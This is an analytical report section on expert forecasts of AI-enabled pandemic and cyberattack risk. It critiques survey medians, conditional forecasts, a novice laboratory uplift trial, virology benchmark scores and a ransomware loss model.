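The institute's charts show a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval indicates how much the median might have differed with another sample of similar experts. It narrows as the panel grows, even if the panellists disagree as much as before, so it does not show the range of expert opinion.

The later survey gives a better idea of that range. Its 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists also had a median estimate of 0.3% for 2028, for an event that included outbreaks causing at least $1 trillion in damage. Parry and colleagues report that a quarter of the participants answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more. These two figures differ by a factor of 200 and correspond to about one such outbreak in 20,000 years and one in a century.

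The choice between median and mean matters a great deal when answers are this far apart. If the top quarter of the panel gave 4% on average, the mean would be above 1% even if everybody else had answered far lower. An official estimating expected deaths needs something closer to the mean, because a small chance of the worst case adds heavily to the expected toll. An official who distrusts a few very alarmed panellists would prefer the median.

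The rise "from 0.3% to 1.5%" also compares the medians of two sets of answers, and those medians need not come from the same expert. For example, three experts might first estimate 0.01%, 0.3% and 2%. If the first expert raises her estimate to 1.5% when assuming the capability and the other two change nothing, the median rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, although no expert's estimate rose fivefold. The real panel was surely less extreme, but the median of the experts' individual increases would describe uplift better than the gap between the two medians.

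Superforecasters made predictions similar to the experts'. Their agreement is some evidence for the predictions, because the two groups reason from different starting points. But it is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be, because both groups could read the same small literature on biological attacks, and they shared at least one mistake. Both expected LLMs to take until about 2030 to reach the capabilities in the scenarios, but an LLM matched the best virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025.

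### What a conditional forecast does and does not tell

TIME covered the study under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The word "make" is causal, but the experts estimated how likely the epidemic would be in a world where LLMs pass the test. Their estimates combine the harm the skill would do with whatever else they would infer about the world from LLMs having it.

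Let E be the epidemic and C the assumption that an LLM has matched the best team. The conditional probability P(E | C) is the chance of E among all the futures in which C happens. Statisticians write P(E | do(C)) for the chance of E if someone brought C about without changing anything that leads to C. The first supports reading C as a sign of E, and the second supports reading it as a cause. The two probabilities differ whenever something else, such as rapid progress in AI generally, makes both C and E more likely.

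Suppose a forecaster, Fay, imagines 1,000 possible futures. AI advances rapidly in 100 of them and slowly in the other 900. LLMs match the virologists in 80 of the rapid futures and 20 of the slow ones. Without that skill, the risk of an epidemic would be 0.15% in a slow future and 0.9% in a rapid one, because other AI tools for biology would also have improved. The skill adds 0.75 percentage points to the risk in either case.

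Her unconditional forecast is the average over all 1,000 futures:

P(E) = 0.1 × 0.9% + 0.9 × 0.15% + 0.1 × 0.75% = 0.3%

The last term is there because the skill exists in a tenth of the futures. In the 100 futures where LLMs pass the test, 80 are rapid and 20 slow, so

P(E | C) = 0.8 × 0.9% + 0.2 × 0.15% + 0.75% = 1.5%

If somebody gave LLMs the skill in every future, the mixture of rapid and slow futures would not change:

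P(E | do(C)) = 0.1 × 0.9% + 0.9 × 0.15% + 0.75% = 0.98%

Fay's answers match the panel's medians, 0.3% and 1.5%, but she thinks the skill itself adds only 0.75 points. If it were taken away in the futures where it has arrived, she thinks the risk would still be 0.75%, well above 0.3%. A second forecaster, Greg, believes that the pace of AI affects the risk only through this skill. He puts the risk at 0.17% without the skill and 1.5% with it, and he too gives LLMs a 10% chance of acquiring it. His forecasts are therefore also 0.3% and 1.5%, but he attributes 1.33 points to the skill. A safeguard that blocked the skill completely would reduce the risk almost twice as much by Greg's estimate as by Fay's. A regulator cannot determine from the panel's two medians which of them the experts resemble.

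If an LLM matches virologists on the test years earlier than expected, that suggests AI is advancing faster than forecast, including systems for planning and protein design. It might also mean that the test was easier than its designers thought. In that case, the test deserves less trust, and the risk estimate should rise by less than the conditional forecast implied. An early pass might also alarm governments into acting before 2028, which would lower the risk.

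A high score on the test also doesn't guarantee practical skill. The AI company Anthropic reports that its model improved on the same test and notes that the human baseline comes from scientists answering questions within their own speciality. Like Jackson and colleagues on benchmarks in general, it cautions that a quiz score is not enough to judge the risk. A virologist who knows why a cell culture died also knows how to handle the next one, but a beginner who gets the same explanation from an LLM may still fail at the bench. An expert who assumed that a high score meant practical skill would therefore have given a higher forecast than one who did not.

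To be consistent, a forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if LLMs have the capability must give that condition at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. This fits a panel that mostly expected the capability after 2030. It also means that the 0.3% came from people who thought LLMs would probably not have the skill by early 2026. Now that LLMs have it, 0.3% is out of date as a forecast, though not necessarily as an estimate of the risk without AI. The panellists might not move to 1.5%, and FRI told TIME that it planned to ask them again.

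### A model that states the causes

One of the co-authors, Righetti (2025), used a different method to estimate risk from test results. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents a model in which AI can affect risk only through named parameters. The model covers attacks by one to five people, acting without a state or organisation behind them, that lead to an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. This event is narrower than the panel's because it excludes accidents, governments and larger groups, but wider because its death threshold is lower.

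The model has six parameters:

- the number of people with a given level of training;
- the share of them who could synthesise a virus in a laboratory;
- the share whom operational obstacles, such as the police, would not stop;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attack takes off as an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti estimated these from case studies of bioterrorism, rates of comparable events in other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey. He then assumed that AI raises the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who can synthesise influenza from about 1% to about 11%, and that it also helps attackers produce satisfactory plans. He doubled the share of these graduates who would try, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million, which is a guess about how people would respond to an easier task. He left the chance that an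 attack takes off at 20% and the potential deaths at 2.5 million.

In Righetti's model, the AI capabilities raise the yearly probability of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti's 90% range for the higher probability is 0.15% to 13%, so the 1.0% figure is very uncertain even if one accepts the model's structure. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and made their own estimates. Their median probability was 0.1% without the AI capabilities and 0.6% with them, and their estimates with the capabilities ranged from 0.1% to 3.3%.

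These increases of six or seven times are close to the panel's fivefold increase, but the agreement is weak corroboration because Righetti helped write the panel study, FRI helped run his survey, and the two studies define both the epidemic and the capability differently. The model's advantage is that critics can examine and change its assumptions. Someone who thinks that easier methods would not lead more people to try can set the share who try back to 0.03 per million and recalculate. A critic of the panel's 1.5% would have to guess what the experts had assumed about motivation. However, the model can only include the routes that its builder thought of. Righetti suggests reading his figures as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at that level.

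### How far the safeguards would help

To assess safeguards, Williams and colleagues first had the experts assume that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza. They then added two sets of measures. Under the first, AI companies would keep the internal parameters of their most capable models private (closed weights) and protect those models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Under the second, major economies would legally require companies that supply custom-made DNA and related genetic material to check customers and orders for signs of danger.

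With both measures, the median forecast for the 50% scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, and the risk in the 10% scenario also returned close to the baseline. If these forecasts are right, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the 0.95 percentage points that the capability had added.

Two measures can achieve this together even if neither could alone, because an attacker has to get help from a model and also obtain the material. If each measure independently stopped two out of three attackers, one in nine would get past both. The added risk would fall from 0.95 percentage points to about 0.11, for a total of about 0.4%. With only one measure, a third of the added risk would remain, and the total would be about 0.62%. The experts may not have reasoned this way, but the example shows why the 0.4% doesn't support either measure on its own.

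The estimate also depends on how completely the measures work. Closed weights help only if no comparable model is freely available, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can try to remove its restrictions. Screening in the major economies leaves suppliers elsewhere that do not screen, and attackers will look for them, so screening nine-tenths of all orders would probably stop far fewer than nine-tenths of the attackers who know about it. Righetti rated obtaining materials as easier than the laboratory work, partly because some suppliers do not screen at all.

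When the experts answered, such screening was far from universal. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes a US system that stayed largely voluntary for decades, with federal guidance issued only twice, ten years apart, and no binding enforcement. The Biden administration later made federal research money conditional on buying from companies that screen, and an executive order by the Trump administration emphasised enforcement and wider coverage. The experts' 0.4% therefore applies to a regime that did not exist, and it does not account for how likely governments are to create one. If an official thinks full adoption has a 30% chance and the risk without it is 1.25%, the overall risk is about 1.0%.

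Fay's difficulty applies here too. In a world where all major economies pass a screening law, governments are probably also attentive to biological threats in other ways, such as how they watch for outbreaks. An expert who pictured that world would attribute some of the benefit of those other precautions to the law. A legislature needs an estimate of what the law would do if it were the only change to the present world.

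Screening would also hinder attackers who don't use AI. If it lowered the risk unrelated to AI from 0.3% to 0.2%, a total risk of 0.4% would include 0.2 percentage points from AI, twice the 0.1 points found by subtracting the 0.3% baseline. To separate the two risks, researchers would need to ask for the epidemic's probability with mandatory screening and no new AI capability.

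## What happened when forecasts about AI and biology could be checked?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2028 yet, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panels also made predictions that could be checked within months. The panels underestimated AI in one case and overestimated it in another. Most participants in the 2025 study expected AI to match the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test after 2030, but it did so by April 2025. A second panel expected AI to more than double the share of novices who could complete a set of laboratory tasks, but a randomised trial found no such gain.

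### How the virology test works

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a test-taker can give the kind of help that a virologist gets from a colleague when an experiment fails. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists with an average of almost six years of research experience wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Each question describes a situation, and the test-taker has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

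Each question has four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for picking every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten.

SecureBio set a human baseline by giving virologists questions from the areas in which they considered themselves strongest. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except LLMs and colleagues (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). The virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of them on the questions they had answered.

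The strict scoring makes this gap look larger than the underlying difference in knowledge. Suppose every question had seven statements, and a virologist judged each one correctly 81% of the time, independently of the others. She would get 0.81⁷, or about 23%, of the questions right. A model that judged about 89% of the statements correctly would get 44% of the questions right. Both would judge most statements correctly, and the model would make a little over half as many mistakes as the virologist.

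The answer key also favours LLMs somewhat. Correct answers are those that a few virologists agreed on, so a low human score shows that individual specialists often disagree with the consensus in their own field. SecureBio suspects that LLMs do well because their training data contain the views of many specialists. It also noticed a few questions on which the LLMs consistently disagreed with the key, and the experts may be wrong on those.

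### A threshold that fell years early

The panel had forecast when AI would match a team of virologists, which is harder than beating an individual virologist because team members can pool what they know. After the forecasts were in, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a study with SecureBio to measure how well such teams did, and found that o3 had already matched the best one. Most of the experts had expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The institute thinks LLMs had probably also reached a second capability in the survey, strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats.

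Much of the panel's error was in judging what LLMs could already do. By SecureBio's scores, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was already better than the median virologist in February 2024, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat three-quarters of virologists. The panel gave its estimates in the months after that. An expert who thought LLMs still lagged behind an ordinary virologist could reasonably have expected it to take years for one to beat a team of virologists. The organisers might have prevented this by testing the newest LLMs beforehand and showing the panel the scores after its first round of estimates.

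One miss doesn't prove that the panel was badly calibrated. A forecaster whose median date is after 2030 can still give some probability to 2025. The panel's figures were consistent with a chance of up to 20% that an LLM would pass by early 2026, and events with a 20% chance happen quite often. The second capability is little extra evidence of poor calibration, because the same fast progress probably explains both. But the superforecasters made the same mistake as the experts, so a good record in geopolitical tournaments did not prevent it.

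LLMs have since extended their lead over experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the 107 text-only questions of a revised version of the test. Experts scored 21.1%. The best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, and several others passed 50%. The questions differ from those that o3 answered, so the rise from 43.8% is not an exact measure of progress. The availability of this skill in models that no company can withdraw matters more for the panel's forecasts, because the median of 0.4% with safeguards was based on the assumption that the most capable models would stay closed.

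### What novices managed in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether beginners can use an LLM's advice in the lab. The researchers ran it for Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with LLMs and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet only.

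For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. Active Site gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The trial had five tasks. Three formed the core of the work needed to make a virus:

- keeping human cells alive over several generations;
- assembling pieces of DNA in the right order;
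- using cells to produce adeno-associated virus, which researchers commonly use to carry genes.

The AI group could use the newest LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. For the other group, Active Site blocked LLMs on the laptops and the network. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from, and the team had registered its main measure in advance. These precautions matter because the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of the funders.

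Four of the 77 novices with LLMs (5.2%) finished all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with LLMs cutting novices' chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

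Other results suggest that LLMs helped a little. In the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The team broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the team estimated a 1.4-fold gain for a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this model after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison.

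Session records help explain why expert-level advice helped so little. LLMs gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task they frequently produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could hardly tell. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed an LLM a picture of their work. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

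### What the forecasters had expected

While the trial was running, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of the result. Parry and colleagues asked the 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists in their survey to make them. The table shows median forecasts of the share of novices who would finish the core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Second figure divided by first |
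|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

The trial is much stronger evidence against some of these forecasts than others. If the true success rate with the internet alone had been 12%, five or fewer successes among 76 people would have happened about one time in eleven, so that forecast could be right. If the true rate with LLMs had been 27%, four or fewer successes among 77 people would have happened about one time in a million. The superforecasters' 16% is less implausible but still unlikely, since at that rate so few successes would happen about four times in a thousand. The forecast ratio of 2.3 lies inside the trial's confidence interval. The forecasters were clearly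 wrong about how many novices would succeed with an LLM, but the trial was too small to show that they were wrong about the relative gain.

Virologists forecast the success rates least accurately, although they know the work best. People who have done a procedure hundreds of times may have forgotten how many ways it can go wrong. Active Site's advisers also misjudged which tasks were hard. They expected most novices to fail at cell culture, because researchers usually learn it at a colleague's side, but over half of the internet-only group succeeded. On the relative gain from LLMs, the virologists' forecast of 1.3 was closer to the trial's results than any other group's in the table. It matches the pooled model's estimate for the core tasks, though the range around that estimate includes every group's answer.

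Parry and colleagues call the ranking of the groups robust, which somewhat overstates the evidence. Their tests compare each group with the rest of the panel. For the virologists, the p-values are 0.065 for the AI group's result and 0.179 for the internet-only result. For the superforecasters, they are 0.239 and 0.727. All four are above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The team also redrew its sample of forecasters at random many times. The order (superforecasters lowest, then biosecurity experts, then virologists) held in more than 75% of the redraws, so it may have failed in nearly a quarter of them.

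Forecasters' overall scores on 12 questions that the trial resolved are better support for the ranking. The 15 best forecasters were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. But all 12 questions were about the same trial, in which most success rates were lower than expected, so anyone inclined to give low numbers would have scored well. On the virology test, forecasters erred by expecting too little of AI. The superforecasters' caution may have helped them on the trial and hurt them on the virology test, and two outcomes are too few to tell whether they were skilled or just cautious.

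### How the trial changed forecasts of an epidemic

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the result of the trial and one another's forecasts. Their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Of the 15 who had predicted the trial best, six lowered their forecasts, eight kept them and one raised theirs, and the group's median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

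Leaving a forecast alone after such a surprise may look stubborn, but the answers to another set of questions suggest a good reason. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer LLMs, and to say how likely the outbreak would be for different results. The median was 0.3% if 5% of the novices succeeded, 0.7% if 25% of the AI group did and only 5% of the others, and 1.3% if half succeeded. These three points lie almost on a straight line:

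risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.022 × (success rate in %)

Extending the line to a success rate of zero still gives a risk of about 0.2%. On this reading, the forecasters thought that most of the present risk comes from sources other than novices, such as laboratory accidents, governments and trained scientists. A trial of novices could not remove that part of the estimate. The calculation is rough, because each point is a median and may come from a different person.

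The same line also shows an inconsistency in the forecasts. Before the result, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, and would presumably have expected at least as much from a repeat with better LLMs. At 27%, the line gives a risk of about 0.8%, but the median forecast at the time was 0.3%. If the forecasters already held this view of how laboratory success translates into risk, their original forecast should have been more than twice as high, and learning the true result should have cut it by more than half, rather than by a third. The forecasters moved in the direction their conditional answers implied, but their overall forecasts had never fully reflected those answers.

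### When the virology condition came true

The 2025 panel's forecast of 1.5% can be tested in a similar way. It was conditional on an LLM matching the best team of virologists by early 2026, which happened almost a year before that date. If conditional forecasts predict what experts will believe once the condition is met, a survey taken afterwards should have given a median near 1.5%. The survey on the trial began after LLMs had passed the threshold, but its first-round median was 0.3%, the same as the 2025 panel's unconditional forecast. The upper quartile was 1%, so at most a quarter of participants can have given a forecast as high as 1.5%.

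The comparison has weaknesses. The two studies had different panels, and answers in the later one varied so widely that the choice of people alone could plausibly shift a median by a factor of two or three. The later survey also counted outbreaks based on economic damage alone, but this should have made its forecasts higher, so it can't explain the lack of an increase.

The later panel thought LLMs were already a considerable help in the laboratory, expecting them to raise novices' success from 12% to 27%, so ignorance of what LLMs could do is a possible but weak explanation. A change in the world since the first survey could also have played a part. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes how Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic training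 to make such weapons. Forecasters who thought other companies would do the same had a reason to expect less harm from a given capability.

The most likely explanation is that the 2025 panel read too much into the test. The two panels agree closely when the condition concerns what people can physically do. The 2025 experts gave 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and the later panel gave 1.3% if half of the novices completed the laboratory tasks. Their estimates differ when the condition is the LLM's test score. When an LLM that outscores virologists is hypothetical, an expert can easily imagine that it would also turn beginners into virologists. By the time of the later survey, such LLMs had existed for months without visibly having that effect.

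This matters to anyone who wants to write such forecasts into a safety policy. A company might decide in advance that an LLM with a certain score needs the safeguards appropriate to a 1.5% risk. If the experts no longer believe the 1.5% figure when an LLM reaches that score, the company has to choose between their old judgement and their new one. The new judgement is based on more information, but people also get used to a danger when nothing has gone wrong for a few months, and a rule fixed in advance protects against that. To find out whether the experts had learned something or just got used to the danger, the institute would have to ask the original panel the original question again, and ask those who did not raise their forecast what had changed their minds.

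### Why novices did well on a computer and not at the bench

Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Scale AI and SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that can be solved entirely on a computer, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Novices had up to 13 hours for some problems. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

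This study and Active Site's trial both included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better technology can't explain why the gain was fourfold on a written test and too small to detect in the laboratory. The difference between the tasks can explain it. On a written test, a novice who copies a good answer from an LLM gets the LLM's score, though the novices often did worse than the LLMs working alone. In the laboratory, a novice who has a good answer still has to carry out the work.

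Low starting scores also partly explain the size of the ratio. Going from 5% to 21% correct is a fourfold gain, but four answers in five are still wrong. The study was small. Ten people without a scientific background did all the written tests, alternating between problems with and without LLMs, while 47 people with technical training did the programming problems, usually one each. A few participants found some of the questions posted online. Still, chance or a handful of leaked answers are unlikely to produce an interval with a lower bound of 2.63.

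AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues for taking the written tests seriously. It says the world has been fairly safe because only a few hundred virologists from top programmes have had the skills to start a pandemic, and almost none of them want to. If LLMs give the same skills to hundreds of millions of people, an intentional release becomes far more likely. This argument holds only if access to an LLM gives people those skills, and Active Site's trial is the best available evidence that in 2025 it did not.

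Ho and Berg are more cautious about both kinds of evidence. They argue that a poor score on a written test is reassuring, since an LLM that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be much help, but that a good score is ambiguous. They consider the Virology Capabilities Test more informative than other common tests because it covers practical knowledge that textbooks leave out. They also warn that a laboratory trial exaggerates the danger if the organisers supply a laboratory that an attacker would have to build in secret, and understates it if determined attackers would work for longer than eight weeks.

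The laboratory trial is the better guide to whether an LLM lets a beginner make a virus, because it includes the steps at which beginners fail. Its results should also lower some of the numbers in risk models. Righetti's model assumed that AI would raise the share of science graduates able to make influenza virus elevenfold, while the trial's range for a typical task ends at a 2.6-fold increase. His figure describes a future level of capability and an entire project, so the trial does not refute it, but no laboratory measurement so far comes close to it. The written tests are better at showing where LLM capabilities are heading, and they are cheap enough to repeat for every new LLM.

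The trial provides much less evidence about people who already have some training, because its participants were close to complete beginners. A biology graduate would more easily spot a wrong DNA sequence or ask the right follow-up question. Zhang and colleagues also tested only novices. There are far fewer graduates than novices, but graduates need less help, and they are central to the risk in Righetti's model.

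The trial's other weakness is its age. Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced AI, and newer LLMs less often make errors like the wrong DNA sequences that held back the trial's participants. In Reflection AI's comparison, three open-weight models succeeded in every scored attempt at a computer exercise in DNA design. But better LLMs don't guarantee better results from the people using them. Reflection AI also gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan, on paper, how to recreate a dangerous virus. Half used its own model and half used Kimi K3, which had scored 50.5% on the virology test. Seventeen plans scored zero. The exercise had no group that used only the internet, so it can't show how much the LLMs helped, but it suggests that novices in 2026 still struggled to get expert work out of them.

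A repeat of Active Site's trial would test this directly, and the forecasters have already predicted its result. After learning the outcome of the 2025 trial, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, only a result of five successes would fall in that range, and chance alone could easily produce three or eight. The range is narrow because the forecasters' best guesses moved together after they saw the same result and one another's answers, much as the answers of Dalkey's students did, so it doesn't measure how uncertain the outcome is.

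## How have expert panels estimated losses from AI-enabled cyberattacks?

Cyberattacks happen every day, so a panel on cyber risk has far more evidence than a panel on epidemics. Police forces and security companies publish counts of attacks and victims' losses, but these figures don't show how much would change if criminals had a better LLM. Panels have approached this in two ways. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, splits an attack into factors, asks specialists how AI would change each one, and multiplies the answers to estimate the yearly loss in dollars. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to predict the total loss that the FBI will report.

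### How an attack becomes a yearly loss

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected loss from one type of attack as

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They break down an attack's chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what intruders do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving from one computer to the next. An attack fails if any necessary tactic fails, so its overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each tactic, given that the one before it succeeded.

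In their worked example, a ransomware gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a website or device that faces the internet. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts its files and demands money for the key. The table shows the baseline estimates, which assume no useful help from AI. The researchers thought there was a 5% chance that the true value was below each low figure and a 5% chance that it was above each high one.

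| Factor | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs that attack in this way | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | – | 6.4% | – |
| Average ransom per success, counting victims who don't pay | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.3 million | $0.65 million | $1.5 million |

Multiplying the best guesses gives a baseline loss of about $102 million a year.

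Even without AI, these figures depend heavily on judgement. To count the gangs, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 "affiliates", the gangs and individuals who rent ransomware from its developers, and assumed that 200 were gangs of this size. They then assumed that 40% of those gangs attack companies this small, 40% of that group both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of the gangs that do both get in through this type of flaw. That left about ten gangs. They had three estimates for the number of attempts: 150 from the gang's working hours, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from how often a gang would need a payout to stay motivated. They settled on 200.

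The choice of source for a single input can double the estimated loss. Murray and colleagues put the share of gangs that both steal and encrypt data at 40%, the most directly usable figure they had, but security companies report data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Using 90% instead would give about 21 gangs and a yearly loss of more than $200 million.

The researchers checked the result against outside evidence. If every affiliate earned as much per person as the gangs in the model, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, put the total for 2024 at $813 million. The two figures are reassuringly close, but the comparison tests only the product of the factors. A gang that made twice as many attempts and succeeded half as often would collect the same ransoms, but AI could help it in different ways.

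### Why small disagreements grow

Because the factors multiply, modest disagreements about each can produce a very large disagreement about the total. If AI raised each of the four factors 1.2 times, the yearly loss would rise about 2.1 times (1.2⁴). If it doubled each factor, the loss would rise 16 times. Two experts with these views would differ less than twofold on each factor but almost eightfold on the loss. The chances of success at each step of the attack also multiply, so making each of nine steps 10% more likely to succeed would raise the overall chance of success about 2.4 times.

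Disagreements grow this fast only if each expert's answers are consistently high or consistently low. If experts typically differed by a factor of two on each question, but each expert's answers to different questions were unrelated, many of the differences would cancel out, and the loss estimates would typically differ by about a factor of four. In practice, experts who expect a lot from AI probably give high answers to every question.

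Murray and colleagues therefore keep each expert's answers together when they combine them. They use a Monte Carlo simulation, which is a way to calculate with uncertain quantities by drawing random values many times:

1. They fit a curve to each expert's answer for each factor, using the best guess, the range and the stated confidence.
2. The computer picks one expert at random.
3. It draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies them into a yearly loss.
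4. It repeats this many times, 100,000 in one set of results, and the losses form a distribution.

The average of this distribution can be well above the product of the best guesses, because the ranges extend further above the best guesses than below them. For quantities such as the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues use a curve whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose, as a simplification, that the low and high figures in the table are the limits. The mean number of gangs would then be 13.5 instead of 10, and the mean number of attempts per gang 229 instead of 200. The product of these means is about 3,100 attacks a year, compared with 2,000 from the best guesses. An insurer who planned for 2,000 would set aside too little money for an average year.

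### What five experts made of a malware step

SaferAI first tried to connect test results to these factors in its March 2025 malware pilot, which covered only one step of an attack. The specialists received descriptions of five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles from competitions. The fastest human teams had taken from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours per task. For each task, the specialists assumed that it was the hardest one the LLM could solve.

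The criminal group's estimated chance of success rose from the 25% baseline to 30–35% with the LLMs of the day, and to 40–65% with an LLM that could solve every task used. Only five people's answers lie behind these figures, because Murray and colleagues left out two of the seven specialists who finished. Three of the five had been in one discussion group and two in the other. Their final answers were:

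| Fastest human team's time on the hardest task the LLM can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35%, 45%, 45% | 27%, 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32%, 40%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55%, 60%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

For the hardest task, two of the five experts thought such an LLM would help a criminal group moderately, and three thought it would nearly triple the group's chances. None of their answers lies between 40% and 65%. The published range describes the uncertainty around an average of these two opposed opinions, which is the problem Morgan warned about.

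The groups disagreed about what the puzzles measure. Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an LLM that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B argued that puzzles are isolated problems, whereas real malware has to work in a messy environment, and few criminals know how to get good work out of an LLM. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their focus from how hard a task was to whether it resembled a real network. Both groups had the same materials and procedure, and the members of each largely agreed with one another. If SaferAI had run only one group, it would have published a narrow range, with no sign that another five-minute discussion could produce a different estimate.

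Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles of this kind would not help, because the experts disagreed about how to interpret the scores. They recommended tests closer to the real task, such as uplift studies. Other flaws in the design are easier to fix. The tasks came in order of difficulty, and some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate each time, which a random order would prevent. Participants also asked how well the company defended itself and how much time the criminals had, which the scenario did not specify.

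### Nine experts with fifty estimates each

For the December 2025 study, SaferAI wrote a much more detailed scenario, the ransomware attack described above, and asked about all of it. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, giving a best guess, a range and a written reason for each of the fifty estimates. The panel followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion between the two rounds. The researchers call the nine a convenience sample, and as in the biology survey, nobody knows how those who declined would have answered.

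To limit the number of questions, Murray and colleagues did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. Four of the nine steps met this threshold, including finding valuable files and sending them out of the network. All four succeed together about 59% of the time at baseline, so an AI that made them certain to succeed would multiply the loss by a further 1.7. The estimates leave out this possible increase.

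The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs and the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, so even a perfect AI could raise the 6.4% chance of success only about 16-fold, while the number of gangs has no similar limit. The experts also differed more about quantities as the benchmark tasks got harder, but the spread of their probability estimates stayed about the same.

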